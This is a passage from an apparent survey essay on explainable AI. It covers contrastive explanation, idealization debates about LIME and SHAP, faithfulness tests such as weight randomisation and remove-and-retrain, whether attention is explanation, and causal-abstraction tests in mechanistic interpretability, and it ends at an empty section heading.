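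Two models can respond identically to every change in their inputs and still have different mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gets the same answer to 36 + 59 as someone who carries the 1, but its method has different parts. For the loan network, a mechanistic explanation might identify one group of neurons that detects missed payments and another that compares debts with income. Researchers can make such a claim precise by matching each group to one variable in a simple causal model and requiring that changing the group has the effect the causal model predicts. If they set the first group to its "missed payment" state, the network should treat a reliable customer as if they had missed a payment.

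It is hard to know how much detail an explanation should include. A complete description of a network's mechanism would list every parameter and calculation, which anyone who has the network already has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see little point in a highly complex description, since the network already serves as a causal model of its own behaviour. But when researchers simplify, they can disagree about what the mechanism is. Two teams studying the same model on an arithmetic-like task proposed inconsistent mechanisms, though both explanations appeared valid.

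### "Why this rather than that?"

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a question, and that the question is incomplete without a contrast. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may mean "rather than approving me", "rather than offering me a smaller loan" or "rather than refusing my neighbour". Each question needs a different answer. The context also determines which facts are relevant. In van Fraassen's version of the flagpole example, a man builds a tower to a certain height so that its shadow will reach a particular terrace, so the shadow helps to explain the tower's height.

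The baseline in a feature attribution plays the part of this contrast. For an input x and a single baseline x′, both Shapley values and integrated gradients give attributions φᵢ with these properties:

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

φᵢ = 0 if xᵢ = x′ᵢ

Because the attributions sum to the difference between two outputs, they explain that difference, not an output on its own. A feature with the same value in both cases gets no credit for the difference. Switching a feature to the value it already has never changes the output, so its Shapley value is zero. Integrated gradients also gives it zero, because the method multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. This is why the successful applicant's income got no credit when the baseline was another well-paid person, but got half the score when the baseline had a low income.

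A baseline is more specific than van Fraassen's contrast between outcomes. Both baselines in the example scored 0, so "Why 10 rather than 0?" does not determine which one to use. The question also has to specify a person, as in "Why did I score 10 when she scored 0?" SHAP normally averages over all customers instead. The average score in the example was 2.5, so SHAP explains why the applicant scored 10 rather than 2.5, even though the model only gives scores of 0 or 10.

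Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's theory lets almost any truth explain any other, given a suitable question, unless he limits what counts as relevant. This matters in practice when the person choosing the question has something to hide. Suppose a lender's network relies heavily on postcode. If the lender's baseline for each refused applicant is an approved applicant from the same postcode, the correct attribution for postcode will always be zero. A regulator who does not know the baseline will see no sign that the network relies on postcode.

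### What people ask for and accept

Psychologists have studied how people explain things to each other, and Miller brought their findings to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey published in a journal in 2019. One of its main findings, as summarised in *Explainable AI* (2017), is that most researchers in these fields think, like van Fraassen, that all why-questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when people leave Q unstated. *Explainable AI* also draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the author of the taxonomy) to argue that a contrast makes the question easier to answer, because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases and can ignore every cause they share.

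Miller also found that people select one or two causes out of very many, and *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) notes that this selection is often biased. Explanation is also social, since one person passes knowledge to another and fits it to what the listener already believes and wants to know. Causes matter more to people than probabilities. A refused loan applicant would find "You missed a payment in March" a more satisfying answer than "People like you default 30% of the time", even if the statistic justified the bank's policy.

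These findings describe what people ask for and accept, but they don't establish what people ought to accept. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) points out that, if human psychology sets the standard, an explanation may not have to be factual as long as it satisfies its recipient. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) likewise attributes to Miller the view that the listener's beliefs and biases affect how adequate an explanation seems. Suppose the bank's network refused the applicant because of her postcode, but the bank tells her that a missed payment made the difference between her and her neighbour. This false answer is still contrastive, selective, causal and suited to its audience.

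The research is still useful for deciding how to present an explanation that has already been checked for accuracy. Most people will not absorb a list of 200 true causes, so a bank has to choose a few, and Miller's findings suggest choosing those that distinguish the applicant from people who got the loan. But the bank should not invent a single cause because people prefer one. If the network added up 40 small effects, a report that names a missed payment as "the reason" is inaccurate, even if readers find it more satisfying.

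### Whether a simpler explanation must be false

Rudin argues that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. This is right if an explanation is a second model meant to reproduce all the predictions of the original. A rule list that reproduced them all would be an interpretable replacement for the black box.

Many explanations do not try to replace the model they explain. The counterfactual explanation "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" describes one fact about the network. It leaves out nearly everything the network does, but it can still be completely true. Rudin's conclusion therefore applies much more to LIME, which builds a substitute model, than to counterfactual explanations.

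She also objects to explanations that leave out too much. In her example, a saliency map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" in a picture looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Each map may correctly show which parts of the picture the network used, but neither shows why it classified the picture as a husky. This objection also applies to explanations that are true but too incomplete to answer the question.

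*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) responds to the objection that post hoc explanations are only approximations by arguing that interpretable models are simplifications too, because they represent the world imperfectly. That is true, but the argument confuses how accurately a model represents the world with how accurately an explanation represents the model. If a bank uses a rule list to decide who gets a loan, the list describes exactly how the bank decided, even though it may predict repayment poorly. A LIME explanation of a neural network can be wrong about how the network made its decision.

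### The comparison with idealized science

Fleisher accepts that these explanations are partly false and denies that this makes them worthless. He reconstructs the critics' case, which he calls the rationalization objection, as follows:

1. The explanation computes a different function from the black box.
2. It does not match the black box's outputs perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
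4. Therefore, these explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Other critics state the conclusion more strongly, calling such explanations "fool's gold" that gives only "ersatz" understanding. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) also discusses the "fool's gold" phrase. Fleisher accepts the first two steps of the argument but rejects the third, because the same reasoning would discredit much of science.

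His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n, with R as a constant. The law treats molecules as if they did not attract one another and took up almost no space. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. With textbook constants, both equations give a pressure of about 1 bar for one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, differing by less than half a percent. In a quarter of a litre, the ideal gas law gives 100 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 62. The ideal gas law is false in both cases, but in the first it shows that interactions between molecules hardly matter.

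Fleisher identifies three benefits of such deliberate falsehoods, or idealizations, and finds them in LIME:

- **Simplification:** people can follow a linear formula with a few features, but not a deep network.
- **Flagging:** setting something to zero can signal that it makes no important difference. The gas law does this with molecular attraction, and LIME does it by greying out parts of a photograph.
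- **Focus:** a model can ignore real causes in order to isolate one pattern. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by using a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. LIME ignores what would happen if an applicant's circumstances changed drastically, because small changes are more useful to her.

He counts the three benefits as evidence only if the explanation also passes the usual scientific tests, such as making correct predictions, so not every simple falsehood is a good idealization. He concedes that explanation methods often disagree and that successful uses may currently be rare. He concludes only that nothing in principle prevents a partly false explanation from giving understanding.

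That much seems right, so falsehood alone does not disqualify an explanation. But physicists trust the ideal gas law because they know when it fails, whereas an applicant who receives a LIME report usually has no idea whether hers is one of the failures. Rudin's worry about an explanation that is right nine times in ten therefore still holds when nobody can identify the tenth case. Similarly, flagging works in physics because competent readers know that molecules do interact and recognise the zero as a simplification, but an applicant who sees a zero beside her postcode will take it literally.

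Fleisher replies to sceptics that scientists are in much the same position, because they also know bats and subatomic particles only through imperfect models. The bank is better placed than a biologist, because it can run its network on any application it likes with little effort and compare the result with the explanation. Since checking is so much easier, there is less excuse for relying on an unchecked explanation.

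Fleisher also concedes that people harmed by a decision may be owed its moral justification, and that the reasons they receive must be true. A bank that refuses a loan for one reason but cites low income instead fails to respect the applicant's right to an explanation. Engineers can accept a rougher account. When LIME suggested that a classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies, engineers could treat this as a hypothesis and test it on wolves without snow.

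### Good and bad idealizations

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that idealizations can be valuable, but thinks he shows only that explanation methods aim at good ones, not that they succeed. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, the model's designers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This assumption put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the designers later removed it. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods, but on the theory of idealization that Sullivan adopts from the philosopher Michael Strevens, a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the result.

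She turns this idea into rules that researchers could test. One requires the explanation e to give the same output as the black box b for every input:

b(x) = e(x) for all x

Another rule, called elimination, concerns a single decision. If the explanation implies that some features are irrelevant, removing any of them from the black box's input should leave the decision unchanged. A looser version of either rule only has to hold with a probability above some threshold.

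Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail the demand for identical outputs, citing a comparison in which even the best method reached only about 85% agreement. She knows of no experiment that directly tests elimination, but other researchers have built models whose most important feature LIME and SHAP fail to reveal. This suggests that the methods would not reliably pass such a test.

Requiring identical outputs for every input is too strict, since the ideal gas law would fail at high pressure. Elimination is closer to what an applicant needs, but "removing" a feature is ambiguous unless the test, like the explanation, specifies a contrast. When the successful applicant's baseline is a well-paid person with arrears, her income gets an attribution of zero. The explanation passes if her income is replaced with the baseline's, which is also high, because her score stays at 10. It fails if she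 is given a low income instead, because her score falls to 0.

Sullivan's criticism also applies to counterfactual explanations, although their defenders say they can't be false because they come from the black box itself. Someone still has to choose a few from many true ones, and the right choice depends on the purpose. An applicant who wants to get a loan next year needs to know what she can change, so the bank might tell her to pay off a debt. If her age also counted against her, that advice could be true and useful but hide the reason she would most want to contest.

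Others disagree about how true an explanation must be. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), Páez argues that many machine-learning models can't have a fully true explanation, so researchers should relax that requirement and judge explanations by whether they produce practical understanding. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter compare explanation methods with scientific models in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018). According to Fleisher, who takes the opposite view, they doubt that most methods can provide understanding but make an exception for counterfactual explanations. Páez's proposal works only if practical understanding includes making correct predictions about the model, since otherwise a convincing false story would meet the standard.

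### Explanations as statistics

Fleisher cites Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) as an example of the view that disagreement over terms like "interpretability" is a reason to doubt that the research is useful. Fleisher responds by defining the terms through understanding. A model is interpretable for someone if that person can understand it well enough, and understanding a decision means grasping an explanation well enough to use the causal information in it. Under this definition, a model can be interpretable for its developer but not for a borrower. The definition leaves open how much understanding is enough, so disagreements about whether a model is interpretable could become disagreements about that threshold.

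Rudin suggested calling many so-called explanations "summary statistics". Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) develop this idea in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, which they presented as a position paper at ICML in 2025. They propose to stop asking whether something is an explanation. Just as an average condenses a large dataset into one number, an attribution method condenses a complicated function into a few. They define a statistic of a function as anything that takes a model, a distribution of data and possibly one input, and returns a list of numbers. This includes SHAP, LIME and the nearest counterfactual, as well as measures of a model's error or fairness.

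The definition is deliberately easy to meet, so meeting it doesn't show that a method is useful. To be useful, a statistic also needs an interpretation, meaning a clear relationship to a question people have. Counterfactual explanations have one because they clearly answer "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Bordt and colleagues argue that feature attributions don't, because different attribution methods are all supposed to show which features are important but give conflicting answers.

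One way to argue that a formula captures an intuitive idea is to show that independent attempts to define the idea turn out to be equivalent, as happened in the 1930s with definitions of what a machine can compute. Another is to list the properties that any good definition must have and prove that only one formula has them all. Lundberg and Lee's proof about Shapley values is of the second kind, but it leaves open choices, such as the baseline, that produce many of the conflicts between explanations.

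Disagreement between methods is weaker evidence than Bordt and colleagues suggest. The mean and median of a country's incomes can differ greatly, and people use both to describe a typical income, but each has a clear meaning. Attributions can also disagree and still each have a clear meaning if they answer different but definite questions, as in the loan example. Bordt and colleagues' argument does succeed against attributions presented without a definite question, as they often are.

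The comparison with statistics also leads Bordt and colleagues to expect that most methods like SHAP will be useful mainly to experts. Scientists often misread even a p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, as the probability that there is no effect. People will probably misread SHAP values at least as often. Bordt and colleagues advise against using explanations to judge whether a model is fair when a measure of fairness already exists.

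Bordt and colleagues see the main alternative to their view as the idea that a model's explanations should resemble those people give of their own behaviour, so that users can trust and work with the model. They consider the resemblance superficial and doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as trust. Their argument is persuasive for engineers and auditors, but a refused applicant with no statistical training still needs a reason. They allow for this case by accepting that people can understand counterfactual explanations without special expertise.

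### Virtues of a good explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a way to choose between rival explanations of a network's internals, such as the two inconsistent mechanisms described earlier. They collect explanatory virtues, which are properties that philosophers consider signs of truth. Familiar ones include fitting the data, predicting new data and being simple.

One is co-explanation, which is how well an explanation accounts for several observations together, beyond accounting for each alone. For observations x₁ to xₙ and an explanation E, its size is:

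log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

Suppose a model answers two questions correctly. If the answers are explained as independent, like separate coin tosses, each is correct with probability 1/2 and both are correct with probability 1/4. If they are explained by a shared component that either works or doesn't, each is still correct with probability 1/2, but both are correct with probability 1/2 as well. Dividing the joint probability by the product of the individual probabilities gives 1 for the first explanation and 2 for the second, or 0 bits and 1 bit in base-2 logarithms.

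Another virtue, from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. A bad explanation can absorb any awkward result by adding an exception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would raise this score:

log P(data | E) − complexity of E

An exception that doubles the probability of the data adds one bit to the score. If describing the exception takes five bits, the net score falls by four, so the exception is not worth adding.

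They find sparse autoencoders easy to test but possibly too easy to vary. Some features have little effect on the model's output, so researchers can adjust them freely and add more to the list without much justification. Measuring simplicity by description length, instead of by the number of active features, penalizes longer lists. Picking out one feature from a list of 131,000 takes about 17 bits, so picking out ten active features takes about 170. Doubling the list adds ten bits, although the number of active features stays the same.

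Circuits do well as causal explanations, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that researchers usually study each one in isolation and have few general principles about which circuits a network will contain. They compare cataloguing features to naming beetles without learning how beetles evolved. They are most hopeful about compact proofs, in which researchers use an explanation to prove that a model's accuracy can't fall below some level. Checking every input gives the tightest guarantee, but the proof is very long and offers no insight. A good explanation shortens the proof without weakening the guarantee much. Comparing the proof's length with the strength of its guarantee measures the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy that Rudin and Fleisher argue about, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

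*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a companion paper, argues that explanations are valuable because they compress information and communicate understanding that generalises. Compression alone would bring back the flagpole problem, since a shadow's length predicts the pole's height as concisely as the height predicts the shadow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this by requiring an explanation to be causal before they compare its virtues.

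Their framework helps less when the virtues conflict. They suggest looking for explanations that no rival beats on both accuracy and simplicity, but several may remain, some simpler and some more accurate. Their preference for general laws is also disputable, because biologists have explained hearts and cells in great detail without many universal laws, and an account of one circuit in one network might likewise be a good explanation. The most doubtful assumption is that simplicity is a sign of truth. Training rewards a network for correct outputs, and nothing guarantees that the resulting algorithm is simple. If it isn't, researchers who prefer the simpler of two explanations may be choosing the one that leaves out more of what the network does.

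## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers have no known correct account of how a neural network works against which to check an explanation, so they test consequences that should hold if the explanation is faithful. For example, deleting the words that the explanation ranks as most important should change the model's output. Such tests have shown that some saliency methods produce almost the same map for a trained network and one with random weights, but uninformative explanations can also score well on several of these tests.

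### What the tests assume

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, or by comparing it with reasons that people have marked as correct. Those reasons show what a model ought to use, which may differ from what it does use. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's watermark on the X-ray, a saliency map that highlights the watermark is faithful, but a radiologist would mark it as wrong.

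They found that existing tests relied on three assumptions:

- **Model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- **Prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions about similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- **Linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

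Each of these assumptions can be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a person who carries the 1 get the same sums by different methods, which violates the model assumption. The loan score that requires both a high income and no arrears violates the linearity assumption. A faithful explanation can therefore fail a test because the test's assumption is false.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to how researchers have used the tests, which was usually to find one case where a method failed and declare the method unfaithful. They prefer to measure faithfulness by degree because such a case almost always exists. A method might be faithful enough when the model judges film reviews but not when it answers questions.

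### Randomising the weights

Many saliency maps look like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without consulting any network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether the maps depend on the network at all:

1. Make a saliency map for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
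3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A random network has learned nothing, so the map should change. Plain gradient maps did change, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. An engineer debugging a network with them would have seen much the same picture whatever the network had learned.

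Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The method multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the outline of a bird remained visible even after researchers had randomized several groups of layers. But the positive and negative scores became scrambled almost at once. The method therefore appears to do badly on the test if researchers ignore the signs of the scores, and well if they keep them.

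Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images for the similarity between maps from trained and random networks. Images in standard datasets usually show a single object in the centre. A trained network's map should highlight that object, but a random network may also respond to its shape, so two similar maps could both be right. To avoid this, they joined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, into one image and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a certain group. Guided backpropagation highlighted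 the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation does not ignore the network, although Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods and judged them largely from example maps. It also makes the test less useful, because both methods passed and the test gave no reason to prefer either.

The test can even give bad maps good scores, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A common measure of similarity between two maps is close to zero if their pixels vary independently, so maps of pure noise get excellent scores. But faithful maps should stay partly the same while the lower layers are intact. If those layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the layers above can't either, so the map's values for the lake should be near zero whether the upper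 layers are trained or random.

Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on this test, the reverse of their ranking when the weights were randomized. The argument Binder and colleagues make about lower layers is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change under randomization, but it doesn't justify a map that stays the same after every layer has been randomized.

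*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, still lists weight randomisation as a test of fidelity, along with a newer version that averages over slightly noisy inputs to make the results more stable. The test remains useful for rejecting methods, because a map that stays the same when the weights are randomised can't help anyone debug the network. But a method may also pass because its maps are noisy.

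### Deleting the highest-ranked features

A cheaper test leaves the network alone and alters the input. Researchers delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the output falls. They can also keep only those features and delete the rest. For a model f and an input x, this gives two measures:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top features alone)

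A faithful explanation should have large comprehensiveness and sufficiency close to zero. But suppose a bank gives 10 points to anyone who has a high income or no arrears. An applicant with both still scores 10 if the test removes either one. Comprehensiveness is therefore zero for each feature, and both would wrongly appear irrelevant. The test fails because the linearity assumption doesn't hold when either feature can replace the other.

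*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that researchers measure faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. One way is to check whether the attributions add up to the right total, a property called completeness. SHAP and integrated gradients have this property by design, so a good score on this measure adds no information about them.

Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, the accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in this way was right 63.5% of the time. Most of the information was still there, so the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen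 such images.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues built a test around this finding and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under examination.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, such as the top 30%, with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
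4. Repeat with other percentages, and compare the results with those from deleting pixels at random.

Lower accuracy in the new network indicates a better ranking. The researchers first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

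They then made 540 altered versions of three image collections and trained five networks on each. Rankings from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both calculate a map for several noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the scores and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores themselves, did not beat random deletion.

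Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but the test then examines a different network. Suppose the original network diagnoses pneumonia from the watermark, and a faithful map ranks the watermark first. Once the watermark is removed, the new network may learn to use the lungs and be just as accurate, so the faithful map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide the effect of a deletion, but reply that testing several deletion percentages should reveal a sharp drop in accuracy once all the redundant features are gone. This helps when the features are redundant, but the result still depends on what the new network can learn as well as on what the old one used.

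Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a way to improve ROAR scores without learning anything about the network. They first compared two random deletions on photographs of birds, neither of which used any information about the network. The retrained network was right 62% of the time when they deleted 90% of each image as scattered pixels, but only 5% of the time when they deleted the same area as a single rectangle. Scattered gaps are much easier to fill in because neighbouring pixels resemble one another.

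They then blurred the maps from various attribution methods, which makes the deleted pixels clump together. The blurring didn't use the network, so it couldn't add information about it. Yet one kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. They got similar results with ROAD, a later variant designed to remove other biases from the test. Even without added blur, a map's blurriness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted.

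This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to delete whole objects while the other methods delete scattered pixels. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report how blurry each map is and not to rank methods by ROAR alone, but they do not want researchers to abandon ROAR.

Similar problems affect language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that deletion tests may penalise some methods unfairly because their scores lead the test to remove more information from the prompt. It proposes adjusting for the expected loss of information, so that the amount of text deleted does not by itself determine how well a method does.

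### Planting a known cause

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by making sure they know what a network uses. For example, they might add a small mark to half of a set of X-rays and label each X-ray only by whether it has the mark. Any network that predicts the labels accurately must then use the mark, so a faithful saliency map should highlight it.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets so that the causes of a model's predictions were known. They then tested saliency maps, attention and rationales, which are short extracts that a model selects from a text as the basis for its answer. They found several deficiencies and recommended that new methods pass such a test before deployment. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) uses a weaker test. It varies how often a feature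 occurs in the training data, so that the feature matters more to one network than to another, and checks whether attribution methods score the feature higher in the network where it matters more. Some methods scored it higher where it mattered less.

These tests assume that researchers know what to look for, but a hospital usually does not know what its network has wrongly learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on planted signals and tested whether explanations would reveal those signals to someone unaware of them. Feature attributions, concept-based explanations and lists of influential training examples were all ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also raised false alarms about networks that did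 not use the signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure of the same ability, but argues that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown signals.

A network may also ignore the planted cause. In *AttributionLab* (2023), a network meant to use objects both in the centre and at the edge of an image reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that correctly gave the central object a low score would have failed a test that assumed the network used both. *AttributionLab* proposes setting the network's weights by hand as well as designing the data, so that there is no doubt about what the network uses. But few real networks resemble a hand-written one, and *AttributionLab* acknowledges that tests on designed networks alone may be biased.

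### Whether attention is an explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) concluded that standard attention does not provide a meaningful explanation of a model's predictions. Attention weights had seemed to offer an explanation without a separate method, because the model itself calculates how much weight to give each word. But across a range of language tasks, the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and Jain and Wallace could find very different weights that led to the same prediction.

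Suppose a model classifies the review "dull plot, dull acting" as negative, with nearly all its attention on the first "dull". If someone moves that attention to the second "dull", the model may still classify the review as negative. In that case, the original attention weights can't be the only explanation of the prediction, but they may still correctly describe which word the model used to make it.

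Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the verdict depends on what someone means by "explanation", and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. They proposed four tests:

- Give every word equal weight and see whether accuracy falls. If it doesn't, attention was not doing anything worth explaining.
- Train the model several times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway.
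- Freeze the attention weights from one model and see whether they help a simpler model do the task.
- Train a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first with attention weights as different as possible.

They found such alternative weights, but these did poorly in the simpler model. This suggests that the original weights contained useful information about the task that the alternatives lacked, so the existence of alternatives did not prove attention useless as an explanation.

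In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption, under which similar decisions require similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption and looked for a complete second model. Someone who wants a unique explanation will side with Jain and Wallace, but someone who wants only real information about the model can accept attention as an explanation in some cases. The lack of correlation between attention and gradients is weaker evidence than it seems, because established attribution methods also often disagree with each other.

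Wiegreffe and Pinter worked with recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind current language models. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) said researchers were unlikely to resolve the debate soon.

### Swapping internal states

Tests of an explanation's effect on outputs can't establish that a network follows a particular algorithm, since different algorithms can give the same outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore intervene inside the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it adds the first two, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds the third. The test has four steps:

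1. Give the network 1, 2 and 4. It answers 7.
2. Give it 5, 3 and 6, and record the activity of the chosen neurons, which should represent 5 + 3 = 8.
3. Run the first input again, but replace the activity of those neurons with the recorded activity.
4. Check whether the network now answers 8 + 4 = 12.

If the neurons had stored only the first number, the answer would be 5 + 2 + 4 = 11. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. If every intervention on the algorithm has a matching intervention on the network with the same effect, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

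*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone does not show where the network stores each variable. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, assigns each variable in the algorithm its own separate group of neurons and leaves any unused neurons unassigned.

Networks rarely keep their variables in such tidy groups. The sum of the first two numbers might be spread over hundreds of neurons that also represent other things. Researchers therefore translate the network's activity h into new coordinates with an alignment map φ, replace some of the coordinates, and translate back:

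h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen coordinates replaced)

If φ is a rotation, for example, one new coordinate can represent a combination of many neurons. Most researchers use linear maps like this one because they believe networks represent concepts as directions in their activity. A training procedure searches for the map that gives the highest accuracy.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map, and there is growing evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if non-linear maps are allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm and any network, there is a map that makes the algorithm fit the network.

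The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in a layer, and that for every possible output, some activity in that layer would produce it. The activity then identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can calculate the algorithm's intermediate values itself. After a swap, the map can select whatever activity leads to the required answer, so it can implement the algorithm even if the network does not.

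The researchers confirmed this with networks that could not do the task. In one test, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Ana and Ben went home, and Ben gave the keys to" with "Ana". Models with random weights can't do this, but flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on them. The maps also fitted the smallest trained models, which had not learned the task. In a separate task about whether items match, earlier researchers had found that the network's first layer fitted their algorithms best, but that pattern disappeared with more powerful maps.

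Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. With a linear map, researchers may miss an algorithm that the network uses, but with an unrestricted map they will find one that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a point in between. They also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, so the test could detect a change that training made to the network. This suggests a useful comparison between how complex a map researchers need for a trained network and for a random one.

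In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on random language models with those trained on real ones. In many settings, the two groups scored about equally well, both at reproducing the model's activity and on automatic ratings of how well a label describes a feature. A good average score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random models as a control and measuring how abstract the features are, since simple features may reflect only patterns in the text.

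### Many explanations of one small network

Even without flexible maps, several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculated XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

There are several ways to calculate XOR. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so they are different explanations of the same outputs.

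The researchers used both common search approaches in mechanistic interpretability. In one, they started from candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They tried only two algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in several places. In the other, they started from the network and looked for circuits that could calculate XOR on their own. They found many that did so perfectly, and each could have several valid interpretations.

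Philosophers often accept several explanations of one event when each answers a different question or simplifies in a different way. Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the method fixed, so the explanations they found don't differ in either of these ways. They conflict because they attribute different steps to the same network, or locate the same steps in different neurons.

The result may be less severe for larger tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so researchers have few chances to reject a wrong explanation. A network that handles thousands of inputs gives them more chances, but it also contains far more groups of neurons that might match an explanation by accident, too many to search exhaustively.

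One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. If two explanations both predict what the network will do and let an engineer change its behaviour, either is good enough. This is reasonable for someone who needs only those predictions, but less reassuring for someone who wants to know how the network will behave outside the tests, where the explanations may make different predictions. Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria for people who want a single explanation, and a framework that requires several kinds of evidence for one.

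### Restricting the maps

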